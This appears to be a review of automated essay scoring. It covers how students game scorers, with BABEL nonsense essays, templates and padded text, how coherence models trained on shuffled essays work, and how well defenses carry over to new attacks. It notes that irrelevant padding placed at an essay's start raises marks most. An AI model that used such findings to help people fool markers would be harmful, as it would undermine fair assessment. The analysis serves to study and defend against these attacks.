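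Pooling might also explain why one of the four scorers, the Lexile Writing Analyser, agreed surprisingly well with human marks for audience and ideas in ACARA's study. The Analyser measures the general complexity of a text and ignores the question, and it had been the weakest commercial system in an earlier comparison on the ASAP essays. A program that ignores the question can't measure how good an answer's ideas are. The agreement more likely arose because older students write more complex sentences and also have better ideas. This is good evidence for Perelman's central claim that a scorer can match human marks without measuring the ability the test is meant to measure.

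In December 2017, Australia's education ministers decided against machine marking. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* quotes ACARA as saying the method was still potentially viable but that "concerns still exist for some stakeholders". The decision therefore shows that the public distrusted machine marking, not that the ministers had found a technical failure.

### Effects on teaching

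Perelman considers the effect on teaching a greater danger than nonsense generators, because "that which is tested will be taught". This can happen without anyone cheating. ETS's classroom program Criterion flags every paragraph with fewer than four sentences, which gives teachers a reason to have students pad short ones. Several early scorers gave Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s. When Perelman ran e-rater's grammar checker on 5,000 words by the linguist Noam Chomsky, all 62 errors it reported were false, so a student who trusted such feedback would learn to avoid correct English.

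Detectors can't prevent this because they look for unusual essays. If every teacher recommends long paragraphs, long paragraphs become normal, and the next scorer is trained on essays full of them. Perelman argues that adding a human rater doesn't solve the problem either, since students must then satisfy a "dual audience" of machine and person.

Evidence from Pearson suggests that the effect doesn't depend on what the scorer rewards. Hughes and Clesham report that, because of false beliefs about the scoring, coaches have told candidates in Pearson's English test to imitate a British accent, speak robotically or fill silences with irrelevant material. Making the scorer more robust wouldn't correct these beliefs, but publishing clearer information about the scoring might.

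Students also learn formulas for tests that people mark. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, in which readers found a batch that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. He presents this as evidence that human readers notice coaching, but it also shows that this kind of coaching is older than the automated scoring blamed for it. High stakes may do more to encourage coaching than the use of a machine to mark the test.

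To separate the two, researchers could compare students' writing before and after a test switches to machine marking. ACARA said in 2016 that it would study the effects on writing and teaching, but Perelman found that a later version of its web page no longer mentioned the larger follow-up studies.

*Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes two slower effects of replacing human markers. Teachers who mark exams take what they learn back to their classrooms, so replacing them could reduce schools' understanding of assessment. And a scorer trained on one year's marks may keep applying that year's standards after teachers' ideas of good writing have changed.

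### The testing organisations' reply

Testing companies reply that human raters have faults too. Pearson's *How do you know PTE Academic’s computer marking works?* says that its computer marks like an expert but without "any possible bias", lapses of concentration or variation between examiners. Machines don't get tired, but the claim about bias is wrong because, as Williamson points out, a scorer trained on human marks can learn the raters' biases.

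People aren't very good at recognising gaming either. Pearson's raters often disagree about whether an essay is templated. Hughes and Clesham report similar disagreement about spoken answers, with two raters agreeing on 82.3% of 1,000 responses. Raters may not know the latest templates, whereas software can compare an answer with every known template.

Williamson discusses a counterargument from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who wrote about decisions by judges. Individual judges make mistakes, so courts have procedures to limit and correct those mistakes. Exam boards similarly train and monitor their markers. A fair comparison would therefore set the machine against this whole process, not against one tired rater. That seems right, but the machine's side should then include its detectors and any human checks.

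Pearson's test has moved towards more human marking. From 2022, its template detector could automatically give an essay or certain spoken answers a zero. In 2024, the company began having people mark the content of two speaking tasks and gave raters a label showing how much evidence of gaming the detector had found. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, people and AI now both mark content on seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, and a second person decides the mark when the two differ.

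This supports the sceptics, since Pearson had a detector for its most common form of gaming and still chose to add readers. It also supports the companies, since Pearson kept the detector and uses it to inform those readers. Hughes and Clesham explain that the detector could act alone only in clear cases, because raters disagree about borderline ones. A person can settle a borderline case, but another person might settle it differently.

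In a field test with 998 people, speaking marks with and without the added human rating correlated at 0.95, so adding the rating made little difference to most candidates. It might matter more in the real test, where candidates have more reason to game the scoring.

### Machine alone, human check or second rater

How good a defense needs to be depends on what the machine's mark is for:

| Use | Essays that a person reads | What the defense must achieve |
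|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | None | Catch nearly all gamed essays and almost never penalise honest ones |
| Machine with human check | Some | Send gamed essays to a person without sending too many others |
| Machine as second rater | All | Limit what a gamed machine mark can add, and help raters recognise templates |

A machine that marks essays alone needs much stronger defenses than one whose marks are checked by a person, because nobody corrects a missed attack or a false flag. No defense described so far is strong enough against a wide range of attacks. Weaker defenses may be enough for classroom practice, where a wrong mark does little harm.

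How a testing organisation chooses essays for human checking matters as much as who reads them. New Zealand's qualifications authority (NZQA) used machine marking on more than 55,000 writing assessments, and people checked those near the pass boundary, over a third of the total, according to NZQA's *AI in assessment*. This is a sensible way to catch ordinary marking errors that could change a result, but successful gaming could lift an essay well above the boundary, where nobody would read it.

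Reading a random sample as well would help only slightly. If a detector catches a share r of gamed essays and people read a random share s of the rest, the share of gamed essays that someone reads is

r + (1 − r) × s

Pearson's template detector caught 58% of heavily templated answers in its test. Having people read 5% of the unflagged answers would raise that to only about 60%. This sample is mainly useful for estimating how many gamed essays the detector misses.

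The human reader also has to judge the essay independently of the machine. Williamson warns that reviewers who see the machine's mark may anchor on it or approve it uncritically, and says that having the machine and the person mark in parallel avoids the anchoring. Pearson's gaming labels could influence its raters in a similar way, although without the labels raters might not recognise some templates.

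As a second rater, the machine can do much less damage. ETS introduced e-rater on the GRE purely as a check, but by 2020 its website said that it averaged the human and machine marks when they closely agreed, as Perelman reports. He objects that e-rater therefore provides half the final mark. This overstates what a student can gain by fooling it. If H is the human mark, M the machine mark and t the largest difference allowed before a second person reads the essay, then

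final mark = (H + M) / 2, if |H − M| ≤ t

If the final mark is the average of the human's and the machine's marks, and the two may differ by no more than a threshold t, the final mark can exceed the human's by at most t/2. With a threshold of half a point, that is a quarter of a point. If the machine's mark is only a check and is left out of the average, an essay gains nothing by fooling the machine. Essays that also fool the human rater remain a problem, as does Perelman's dual audience.

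### Rules that require a human reader

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker for the qualifications it regulates, which include the GCSE and A-level exams taken at 16 and 18. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person". In January 2026, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", though promising for checking human marks and training markers. One of its reasons, that language models lack "true semantic understanding", is weak, since a model could mark reliably without understanding in the human sense. Its concern about appeals is stronger, because students can challenge a mark, and a review is difficult if nobody can reliably explain how the machine arrived at it.

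Texas is adding human marking while keeping machine scoring. A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic re-marking by hand on certain reading and language arts tests from the 2027–28 school year. The state chose to start with the December 2025 exams, for students one point away from the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Like New Zealand's check, this selects essays because a new mark could change the student's result, not because they show signs of gaming. Garcia Hernandez's *H.B. No. 148* proposed banning AI scoring of written answers on state tests.

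Neither the English rule nor the Texas rule settles how much human involvement is enough. Williamson leaves open whether having experts monitor the statistics of the machine's marks, without reading the essays, would count as human oversight.

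## Whether detecting shuffled sentences amounts to measuring coherence

The joint system learns about incoherence almost entirely from shuffled essays. Shuffling lets researchers create unlimited labelled examples without paying raters. But students' incoherent essays are more likely to wander off the subject or leave out a step in the argument than to contain good sentences in random order. A model that recognises only shuffles would miss most of these problems.

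### One model with two very different scores

Farag and colleagues tested their coherence model without the scorer. It ranked original essays above their own shuffled copies 94.6% of the time, but above the shuffled copies of all the essays only 68.9% of the time.

Here is an invented example with two essays:

| Essay | Score of original | Scores of two shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 and 0.65 |
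| B | 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.35 |

Each original scores higher than both of its own shuffled copies, so the model gets all four comparisons right. When each original is compared with all four copies, the model gets only six out of eight right, because A's original scores higher than all four but B's scores higher than only two. No single cut-off separates the originals from the copies, because one high enough to flag A's copies also flags B's original. An examiner has only one version of each essay, so a coherence score is useful only if 0.6 means roughly the same thing for every essay.

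The two percentages give a rough idea of how far the real model is from this. Suppose its score is the sum of a base level for each essay, a bonus for the right order and some noise, all normally distributed. An original then outscores its own shuffled copies by 1.61 standard deviations on average, and other essays' copies by 0.49. In raw points the average lead is the same in both comparisons, so the variance of the lead must be about eleven times as large in the second. About 90% of that variance comes from differences between essays that shuffling doesn't affect, perhaps in subject or vocabulary.

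Some of those differences may be legitimate, since a shuffled four-sentence answer can be easier to follow than another student's original. But Farag and colleagues used only highly marked essays, which they assumed to be coherent. They suggest that the model did so well at comparing essays with their own shuffled copies because they had kept the version that did best on that comparison during development. The entity grid's two scores were almost equal, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

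### Texts that people find incoherent

Lai and Tetreault (2018), in *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, collected 4,800 ordinary texts of 100 to 300 words. They took them from a Yahoo forum, emails from Hillary Clinton's office and from the company Enron, and Yelp reviews. Three experienced annotators rated the coherence of each text as low, medium or high, with instructions to ignore grammar and spelling. The researchers then trained models to predict the consensus rating. These are the percentages they got right:

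| Model | Yahoo | Clinton | Enron | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common rating | 41.0 | 55.5 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| Sliding window over sentences | 53.5 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| Average of the sentence vectors | 52.6 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 54.3 |
| Sentences, then paragraphs, then text | 54.9 | 60.2 | 53.2 | 54.4 |

The sliding-window model closely resembles Farag and colleagues' coherence model. In a separate test on the most coherent texts, it told the original texts from shuffled versions about 89% of the time for both sets of emails. The model that averages sentence vectors can't do this, because the average is the same in any order. Yet it predicted human ratings just as well as the sliding-window model, with a mean accuracy of 54.6% against 54.5%. It was also the best model at finding the least coherent texts in three of the four collections, although no model did this well enough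 to be useful.

This result is less damning because the ratings are noisy. The expert raters' agreement was only 0.18 to 0.39 in quadratic weighted kappa. That much noise limits every model's accuracy and can hide real differences between models.

In two of the collections, Lai and Tetreault also read texts on which all three raters agreed. Incoherent forum posts often had very long sentences and drifted into personal anecdotes without returning to the point. Incoherent emails jumped between topics or left out information the reader needed. Reordering the sentences wouldn't repair most of these texts, and Lai and Tetreault recommend that researchers move away from sentence ordering as a test.

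Learners' essays have similar problems. For *DECOR* (Zhang, Diaz and colleagues, 2024), two experienced English teachers judged whether each sentence in 100 mid-level TOEFL essays followed from the text before it. They found 446 of the 1,352 sentences incoherent. The most common reasons were tangential information and weak links between sentences, while contradictions were rare. All 446 were where the student had put them, so a training set that labels original order as coherent would have labelled them all coherent.

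### What models learn from shuffles

A text and its shuffled copy contain the same sentences. Any irrelevant anecdote in the text also appears in the copy, so a model can learn to tell the two versions apart perfectly without learning to detect irrelevance. It may need only simple clues. For example, articles rarely begin with "she".

Farag, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models*, investigated which clues such models use. They trained eight models on shuffled articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, then tested them on the first two sentences of short stories. One story begins "Tyrese joined a new gym" and goes on to explain what his membership allows. In one test, the researchers swapped the two sentences. In another, they replaced the second with a sentence from a different story, "As children they hated being dressed alike." The table shows how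 often the models preferred the original, where guessing would give 50%:

| Test | Window model | Six other models | Model with averaged BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled news articles | 74% | 88–96% | 97% |
| Swapped sentences | 71% | 69–85% | 75% |
| Unrelated second sentence | 51% | 49–55% | 71% |
| Unrelated second sentence, after further training on such pairs | 51% | 54–69% | 95% |

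People preferred the original to the version with the unrelated sentence 94.5% of the time. The window model, again the one most similar to the joint system's coherence branch, performed at about chance, and further training barely helped. That training adjusted only a small output layer, so the rest of the network had probably not kept the information needed to tell the two versions apart.

The researchers also altered 30 pairs of sentences from business news by hand. Seven of the eight models hardly responded when a sentence about customs paperwork required firms to fill in "cups" instead of forms. When the researchers swapped two sentences and put a phrase such as "More specifically" before the pronoun, the models still preferred the original at least 77% of the time, so they weren't just relying on a pronoun at the start. They seem to have learned typical sequences of sentence patterns,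 but not much about whether the sentences make sense together.

The exception used fixed BERT vectors, which training on shuffled sentences could not change. Farag, Valvoda and colleagues suspect that this kind of training makes other models lose useful information about language. If so, adding more shuffled texts could make a model better at detecting shuffles but worse at judging coherence.

*Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) tested five models on practical tasks. One task was to prefer a human translation of a news article to a machine translation, since people find the human one more coherent. The two models that were best at detecting shuffles, with accuracies of 92% and 93%, chose the human translation 49% and 43% of the time. Both translations normally have their sentences in the same order, so a model that has learned about order has little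 basis for choosing between them.

Retraining the models on translations raised the figure from 43% to 77%. The network could evidently learn the task, so the original training examples were a large part of the problem. But it may simply have learned to recognise machine translation instead of coherence, which would be the same problem again.

The models also performed poorly on milder disorder. When the researchers reordered three neighbouring sentences in an article, accuracy ranged from 54% to 67%, even though the models had training data for this task. A student's badly organised essay probably resembles this local reordering more than a complete shuffle.

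### Whether stronger models change the answer

Larger pretrained models can detect shuffled text almost perfectly. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on shuffled news articles for about ten minutes, and it reached 97.8% accuracy. They took this as a reason to distrust the test, because a model trained on shuffles may have learned what shuffled text looks like instead of what makes text coherent. They argue that researchers should test only models that haven't trained on shuffles.

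Even under this rule, a medium-sized GPT-2 got 91% right on news articles by choosing the version it predicted less well as the shuffled one. Laban and colleagues made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences while keeping the order within each block. With blocks of five sentences, GPT-2's average accuracy over three kinds of text fell from 94.5% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on Reddit stories fell to 53.8%. Human readers were tested only on news articles, where their accuracy fell from 97.5% to 94%, though they took longer with larger blocks. GPT-2 therefore relies much more than people do on the transitions between neighbouring sentences.

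The best evidence in favour of shuffling comes from Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*. They trained XLNet, a pretrained transformer, on nothing but shuffled news articles and then gave it other tasks. In each, it had to prefer the more coherent of two texts:

| Less coherent text | Earlier leading model | XLNet, only output layer trained | XLNet, fully trained |
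|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled news article | 94% | 72% | 98% |
| News article with one sentence replaced | 67% | 60% | 92% |
| Wikipedia text with one sentence replaced | 56% | 53% | 71% |
| Story with an implausible ending | 49% | 52% | 72% |
| Summary that people rated lower | 46% | 55% | 65% |

Full training on shuffles improved every result, including those on texts whose sentence order was unchanged. This weakens the argument that shuffles can't teach a model about meaning. A model can detect shuffles without learning about meaning, but if it already encodes a lot about which ideas belong together, it may use that information for the task. XLNet has this information from pretraining, whereas the 2018 coherence model started with little more than word vectors.

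A modern coherence branch should therefore detect more than disorder. It could still have the problem of the two scores, which these results can't rule out because they all come from comparing two texts. The 65% accuracy on summaries is also low, and that is the only test in the table that uses people's coherence ratings.

Developers can also train on other kinds of incoherence. *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) reports that training on several coherence-related tasks improved predictions of human ratings, while unrelated tasks such as translation had little or no benefit. This fits with *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021), which describes coherence as a set of different constraints, including logical relations between events and compatibility with what readers know about the world. Sentence order can provide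 evidence about some of these constraints, but a test of order alone can't show which ones a model has learned.

### Using the overall mark as a measure of coherence

The joint system treats an honest essay's overall mark as its coherence, which Farag and colleagues call "not too strict an assumption" because the two correlate highly. But a high correlation still allows many exceptions. If it were 0.8, the mark would account for 64% of the variation in coherence, leaving 36% unexplained, partly because some essays have good organisation and poor grammar, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues compared five marking schemes for English learners and found that all of them emphasised accuracy, complexity of language, and organisation and development. Of these, only organisation and development is close to coherence.

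The correlation also comes from honest essays, and students who game the scorer are trying to break it. A student who memorises impressive vocabulary, for example, wants the marks that usually go to people who can also build an argument. The joint system trains its coherence branch to agree with the mark on every honest essay, so shuffled essays are its only examples of good language with poor coherence.

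The assumption makes more sense as a basis for flagging essays. Giving both branches the same target for honest essays keeps their outputs close, so few honest essays get flagged. This works whether or not the second branch measures coherence, so a low rate of false flags is not evidence that it does.

Other researchers make the same assumption when they test coherence models on TOEFL essays, whose labels are overall score levels. The best system in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* predicts these labels with 79% accuracy, but reaches only 63% on Lai and Tetreault's texts, which people rated for coherence. Noisier coherence ratings may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a model can predict an essay's overall level from its grammar and vocabulary.

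Researchers could test the coherence branch directly and fairly cheaply by having people rate the coherence of a few hundred ASAP essays, then comparing the branch's scores with those ratings among essays with the same overall mark. If the scores still followed the ratings, the branch would be measuring something beyond the mark.

### Language models as judges of coherence

A large language model can judge coherence from instructions alone, without training on shuffled text, but the published results for learners' writing are modest. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each sentence in their TOEFL essays was coherent with the text before it. Its weighted F1 was 67% without examples and 69% with sixteen. This measure averages the F1 scores for coherent and incoherent sentences in proportion to their numbers, and a program that called every sentence coherent would get about 54%. Disagreement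 between the teachers can't explain much of the shortfall, because their agreement (kappa) on a trial set was 0.83.

In *Joint Modeling*, a Llama model with eight billion parameters predicted 51% of the TOEFL levels correctly from a prompt alone. On Lai and Tetreault's texts it got just over 40% right, which is worse than always choosing the most common rating. Adding to the prompt a list of which sentences shared entities and how they were logically related raised both figures by about six points. Without that list, the model rated a rambling supermarket review as highly coherent because its points were "easy to follow". Fine-tuning raised accuracy much more, to 77% on the TOEFL essays and 59% on Lai and Tetreault's texts.

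GPT-4 and this Llama are well behind current models, so these figures may be a poor guide to what the best models can do, but more recent work still gives reasons for caution. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) found that a judge's coherence rankings had near-zero or negative correlations between Hungarian and its relatives Finnish and Estonian. In English, average coherence scores were between 2.98 and 3.00, at the top of the scale. The texts were machine-generated, so they were probably more uniform than learners' essays, but a testing company can't identify incoherent essays with a judge that gives almost everything the top score.

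*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) examines agreement with human raters on content, organisation and cohesion separately from agreement on traits such as grammar and vocabulary. This tests a model's judgement of coherence better than agreement on the overall mark does, because a model could match the overall mark mainly through traits like grammar and vocabulary.

### Three hard cases

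Suppose an eight-sentence essay has an introduction, six independent reasons and a conclusion. Reordering the reasons doesn't make the essay less coherent, but a model trained on shuffles gets contradictory labels for windows that contain only reasons. The original has six three-sentence windows, and the four that contain only reasons are labelled coherent. In a random shuffle, about 36% of windows contain only reasons, and these are labelled incoherent. Ten shuffled copies therefore give about 21 incoherent examples against 4 coherent ones. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, its best prediction is a 16% chance that such a window is labelled coherent.

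Human readers may also give this essay a low coherence rating. Lai and Tetreault found that many incoherent texts read like a list of points. But readers object that nothing connects the points, whereas the model gives a low score because it classifies their order as probably wrong. Even if the model's score matched the readers' rating, feedback based on the order of the points would be wrong.

A fluent essay that contradicts itself has the opposite problem. Suppose a student writes in the second paragraph that school uniforms end bullying, and in the fifth that they have no effect on it. Every transition is smooth, and no window of three sentences contains both claims, so the joint system's coherence branch can't detect the contradiction however much it is trained. A model that processes the whole essay could detect it, but training on shuffled essays does little to teach it to, because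 the contradiction is in both the original and the shuffled copies. Such essays may be rare in ordinary marking, as they were in the TOEFL sample. They matter more when students try to game the scorer, because a student who joins memorised passages may not check that they agree.

In the last case, a learner puts ideas in a sensible order but uses few connectives. One example in *DECOR* says that advertisements are bad for consumers and continues, "They only show the good features of a product." The annotation scheme counts the second sentence as incoherent because it lacks a marker such as "For example". Many readers would understand the connection without one, and a model trained on shuffled essays will probably accept the sentence because it is in its original place. The right judgment depends on whether the marking scheme rewards connected ideas or explicit connectives. Shuffled essays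 can't settle this, because they contain exactly as many connectives as the originals.

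## Whether a defense carries over to attacks it was not trained on

Shuffling a 23-sentence essay almost certainly produces an order that is new to any model. Farag and colleagues tested the joint system on shuffled essays that were new in this sense but came from the same random procedure as the training examples. Singla and colleagues' trigger detector had a slightly harder test because the trigger words were also new, but the attack still consisted of adding a few words that change the mark. An essay padded with song lyrics or written by BABEL would be a new kind of attack for a system trained on shuffled essays.

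Success on new examples of the attacks used in training is poor evidence that a scorer will resist gaming, because students choose their own tricks and have no reason to choose the ones developers used. It does show that the model hasn't just memorised its training set. Cahill and colleagues describe defending a scorer as often an iterative process, in which developers respond as new strategies come to light. Until they respond, the scorer hasn't been trained to resist the new strategy, and only a test on new kinds of attack can estimate how well it will do.

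### Fifteen ways to spoil an essay

Kabra and colleagues' robustness toolkit is a broad test of this sort for essay scorers. Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Calling Out Bluff*, another version of the same team's paper, describe its 15 tests:

| Type | What the test does to the essay |
|---|---|
| Add | Inserts related Wikipedia sentences, unrelated Wikipedia sentences, song lyrics, political speeches, sentences from the reading passage, true facts, false statements, or repeated sentences |
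| Delete | Removes the beginning, the end, or random sentences |
| Modify | Breaks the grammar, swaps in ill-fitting synonyms, or shuffles the sentences |
| Generate | Replaces the essay with a BABEL essay made from the question's keywords |

For additions and deletions, the researchers varied the amount of text from 5% to 25% of the essay and the position from start to end. If f(r) is the mark for the original essay and f(r′) the mark for the altered one, their main measures are

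N_pos = share of essays with f(r′) > f(r)

μ_pos = average rise among essays whose marks rose

μ_neg = average fall among essays whose marks fell

The rises and falls are percentages of the marking range. The published formulas divide by the total number of test essays, but the results make sense only as averages over the essays affected. Otherwise, some of the essays that gained marks would have gained 71% of the range each. A good scorer would have an N_pos near zero and a μ_neg close to what human raters deduct.

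### The two-stage system against four undefended scorers

The toolkit tested five scorers. Four had no defense: Taghipour and Ng's recurrent network, SkipFlow, the memory network, and EASE, an open-source scorer that uses hand-made features. The fifth was Liu and colleagues' two-stage system, which its designers had trained against shuffled and off-question essays. Most of the 15 tests are kinds of attack that this system was not trained on.

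The last column shows how far up the marking range the BABEL marks were, where 0% is the lowest possible mark. It is calculated from the average BABEL mark on each of the eight ASAP questions.

| Scorer | Added text: average rise / fall | Deleted text: average rise / fall | BABEL essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taghipour and Ng | 6.1 / 27 | 5.9 / 26.4 | 45% |
| EASE | 12 / 6.2 | 9.8 / 5.9 | 65% |
| SkipFlow | 8.7 / 6.9 | 7.6 / 6.6 | 34% |
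| Memory network | 30 / 20 | 30 / 21 | 81% |
| Two-stage system | 14.5 / 23.5 | 14.4 / 23.8 | 92% |

The two-stage system gave BABEL essays the highest marks. On one question, it gave them an average of 53 out of 60, while Taghipour and Ng's recurrent network gave them 33.9. Kabra and colleagues print an example from that question in which both systems gave a BABEL essay 53, but this isn't typical. The toolkit's code page numbers the two-stage system fourth and the memory network fifth, the reverse of the paper's order, so their BABEL results may have been swapped. If so, the two-stage system's figure is 81%, still far above the recurrent network's.

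BABEL essays may score so well here for the same reason they scored well with e-rater. The two-stage system's final step uses essay length, word length, vocabulary size and the number of clauses, and BABEL's long words and elaborate sentences can inflate all of these. The system's coherence network learned from student sentences in the wrong order, and its relevance network learned from sensible essays on other questions. A BABEL essay resembles neither, and it repeats keywords from the question it is supposed to answer.

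When text was added to essays, the two-stage system raised the marks of 36.5% of them, compared with 8.6% for Taghipour and Ng's scorer and about half for the memory network. Even if all the remaining essays lost the average 23.5%, the two-stage system's marks would have fallen by only about 10% of the range overall. The same calculation for Taghipour and Ng's scorer gives 24%.

These percentages are somewhat suspect, though. For every scorer, adding text and deleting text had nearly the same effect, which is odd for such different kinds of damage. The share of marks that rose also hardly changed as the researchers increased the alteration from 5% to 25% of the essay. Taghipour and Ng's scorer lowered 89% of the marks for modified essays, including shuffled ones, but Farag and colleagues found that it ranked originals above their shuffled copies less than half the time. Something other than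 the damage may be affecting the marks, such as a difference in how the software processed original and altered essays. Running unaltered essays through the same steps as the altered ones would test this.

The BABEL results don't have this problem, because they don't depend on a comparison with an original mark. But *Calling Out Bluff* overstates them when it concludes that almost all the scorers gave BABEL essays at least 60% of the marking range, since only three of the five did.

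The researchers added text to essays in two ways, either letting the essay grow or keeping its length constant. When the essay was allowed to grow, N_pos rose by an average of 12% for additions at the start, 7% for those at the end and about 2% for those in the middle. A student who pads an essay with irrelevant material would therefore do best to put it at the start.

### Whether the defenses were switched on

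When Liu and colleagues tested their system on ordinary essays, they removed the coherence and relevance scores, which left it with no particular defense.

*Calling Out Bluff* describes the version with all three scores and labels it "Adversarial Evaluation + BERT" in the BABEL results. But neither the paper nor its code page specifies whether the team retrained the system on spoiled essays or kept the two defensive scores in the final step. If the team trained all five scorers on ordinary ASAP essays, the system would have been close to the undefended version.

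There is some evidence that this happened. The researchers report that on every scorer except EASE, essays with broken grammar gained marks much less often than the other modified essays, which were shuffled or had bad synonyms. A system that had learned to give shuffled essays zero should rarely raise their marks, so shuffling should be among the attacks it resists best. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the synonym test could account for the difference.

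If the defenses were in place, training against two kinds of attack gave no protection against a third. But it seems at least as likely that they weren't, in which case the toolkit tested another undefended scorer and its results are no evidence about whether defenses carry over. The 92% for BABEL essays is therefore weaker evidence against the two-stage defense than it first appears.

### How people marked the altered essays

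Kabra and colleagues had 200 people mark some of the same texts. One group saw the original essay with its mark and then marked the altered version, while the other marked both. The detailed results are less uniform than the team's summary, in which everyone marked the altered essays down:

| Change | Average drop in mark | Raters who lowered the mark | Raters who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | 39.5% | 91% | 6% |
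| Related Wikipedia sentences | 38.2% | 87% | 11% |
| Random sentences deleted | 38.2% | 87% | 11% |
| Song lyrics | 32.8% | 92% | 3% |
| True facts | 29.2% | 89% | 9% |
| Sentences shuffled | 24.2% | 69% | 15% |
| False statements | 23.9% | 80% | 11% |
| Sentences repeated | 15.6% | 72% | 14% |

The second and third rows are identical to the decimal place in the original, so one is probably a copying error. The average drop is about 30%. The researchers chose tests on which the scorers had lowered marks most clearly, so the comparison favours the scorers.

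Readers treated shuffling as one of the milder kinds of damage and took off about a quarter of the mark, whereas the joint and two-stage systems are both meant to give shuffled essays zero. Irrelevant additions bothered readers more and are also much closer to what students do. The order of the rows suggests that a developer training on only one kind of spoiled essay would do better to start with irrelevant additions than with shuffling.

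Human raters also marked essays down slightly more for irrelevant true facts than for false statements, although the team had expected the opposite. Raters cited relevance as a reason in both cases, so they may have cared more about whether a sentence belonged in the essay than about whether it was true.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

The toolkit's developers tested adversarially trained scorers on both the alteration used in training and a different one. The marginal gains were largest when the training and test alterations were the same.

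The researchers list an increase in N_pos, the share of altered essays whose marks rose, among the effects of training. That would mean the scorer had become easier to fool. They may have meant the share whose marks fell, but as published the result is weak evidence either way.

The experiment on short answers by Ding and colleagues is larger. Its results form a grid, with training attacks along one side and test attacks along the other. Let R(a, b) be the rejection rate for attack b after training on attack a, and R(0, b) the rate with no adversarial training. One way to measure how far a defense carries over is

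T(a → b) = [R(a, b) − R(0, b)] / [R(b, b) − R(0, b)]

T is 1 if training on attack a helps against attack b as much as training on b itself, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. Suppose the system rejects 50% of random word lists without training on any attack, 90% after training on word lists and 70% after training on shuffled answers. T is then (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.5.

The main evidence that a defense carried over is that the average rejection rate rose after training on shuffled words. The average covers 25 kinds of attack, including shuffled words, so shuffled answers can account for at most four percentage points of the rise. Any gain beyond that must come from attacks the system wasn't trained on.

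However, 20 of the 25 kinds use the same basic method. They string together pieces of existing text, and differ only in the source of the text, whether the pieces are made of characters or words, and how many characters or words each piece contains (one to five). Training a system on random four-word pieces and testing it on random five-word pieces is therefore only nominally a test on a new kind of attack. A stricter test would leave all 20 kinds out of training. The system's results on the other kinds, such as the answers that GPT-2 wrote, would then matter most.

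### What the successful cases share

Shuffled answers and random letters fool the feature-based system in much the same way. On one chemistry question, it accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters. Ding and colleagues traced this to letter pairs such as "ns", "nv" and "kg", which probably occur in words from good answers, like "constant" and "investigation". A shuffled answer similarly gets credit for its individual words, so a system that relies less on isolated letter pairs and words should resist both attacks.

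Their other countermeasures show the same pattern. When they removed the features for character sequences and single words, the feature-based system rejected all answers of most kinds. The main exceptions were answers built from longer word sequences. The system still had features for those sequences, and it accepted up to 40% of these answers. Adding features for grammatical structure instead helped little overall, and least against GPT-2's answers, whose grammar was correct.

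So a defense seems to carry over when the new attack exploits the same weakness as the training attack, whether or not the two look alike. A simple essay scorer shows why. Suppose that its mark depends on the quality of the vocabulary, v, and on the share of joins between neighbouring sentences that look wrong to it, o:

mark = v − o, with a minimum of 0

The scorer learned the second term by training on shuffled essays. With invented values, it would give these marks:

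| Essay | v | o | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, honest | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Same essay, shuffled | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Same essay with a block of song lyrics | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| BABEL essay | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The lyrics create only two bad joins, one at each end of the block. BABEL's sentences are meaningless, but they contain connectives and recurring keywords, so many of the joins look normal. Training on more shuffled essays would make the scorer better at measuring o, but neither attack depends much on o.

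This also suggests that some defenses should carry over better than others. Perplexity is high for any text unlike ordinary essays, so it may catch several kinds of nonsense, but not a fluent memorised paragraph. A relevance check covers lyrics, speeches and stray facts if it examines each sentence, but perhaps not if it gives the whole essay one score. No single defense covers every weakness, so a developer who wants broad protection needs training attacks that exploit different weaknesses.

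### From artificial attacks to real answers

The most encouraging result comes from a test of spoken English in which candidates answer questions about material they have been given. A small number of real answers are atypical, often because their content is seriously flawed. In *Development of Robust Automated Scoring Models Using Adversarial Input*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2019) first designed features to detect abnormal content, then added artificial atypical answers to the training data. The new scorer gave fairer marks to real atypical answers from past tests and did about as well as the old one on normal answers.

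This kind of evidence is needed for essay scoring because the test answers came from candidates, not from the researchers' generator. The result also fits the pattern above, since the artificial and real answers shared a weakness in content that the scorer's features could detect. Without those features, training on the same artificial answers might have helped less.

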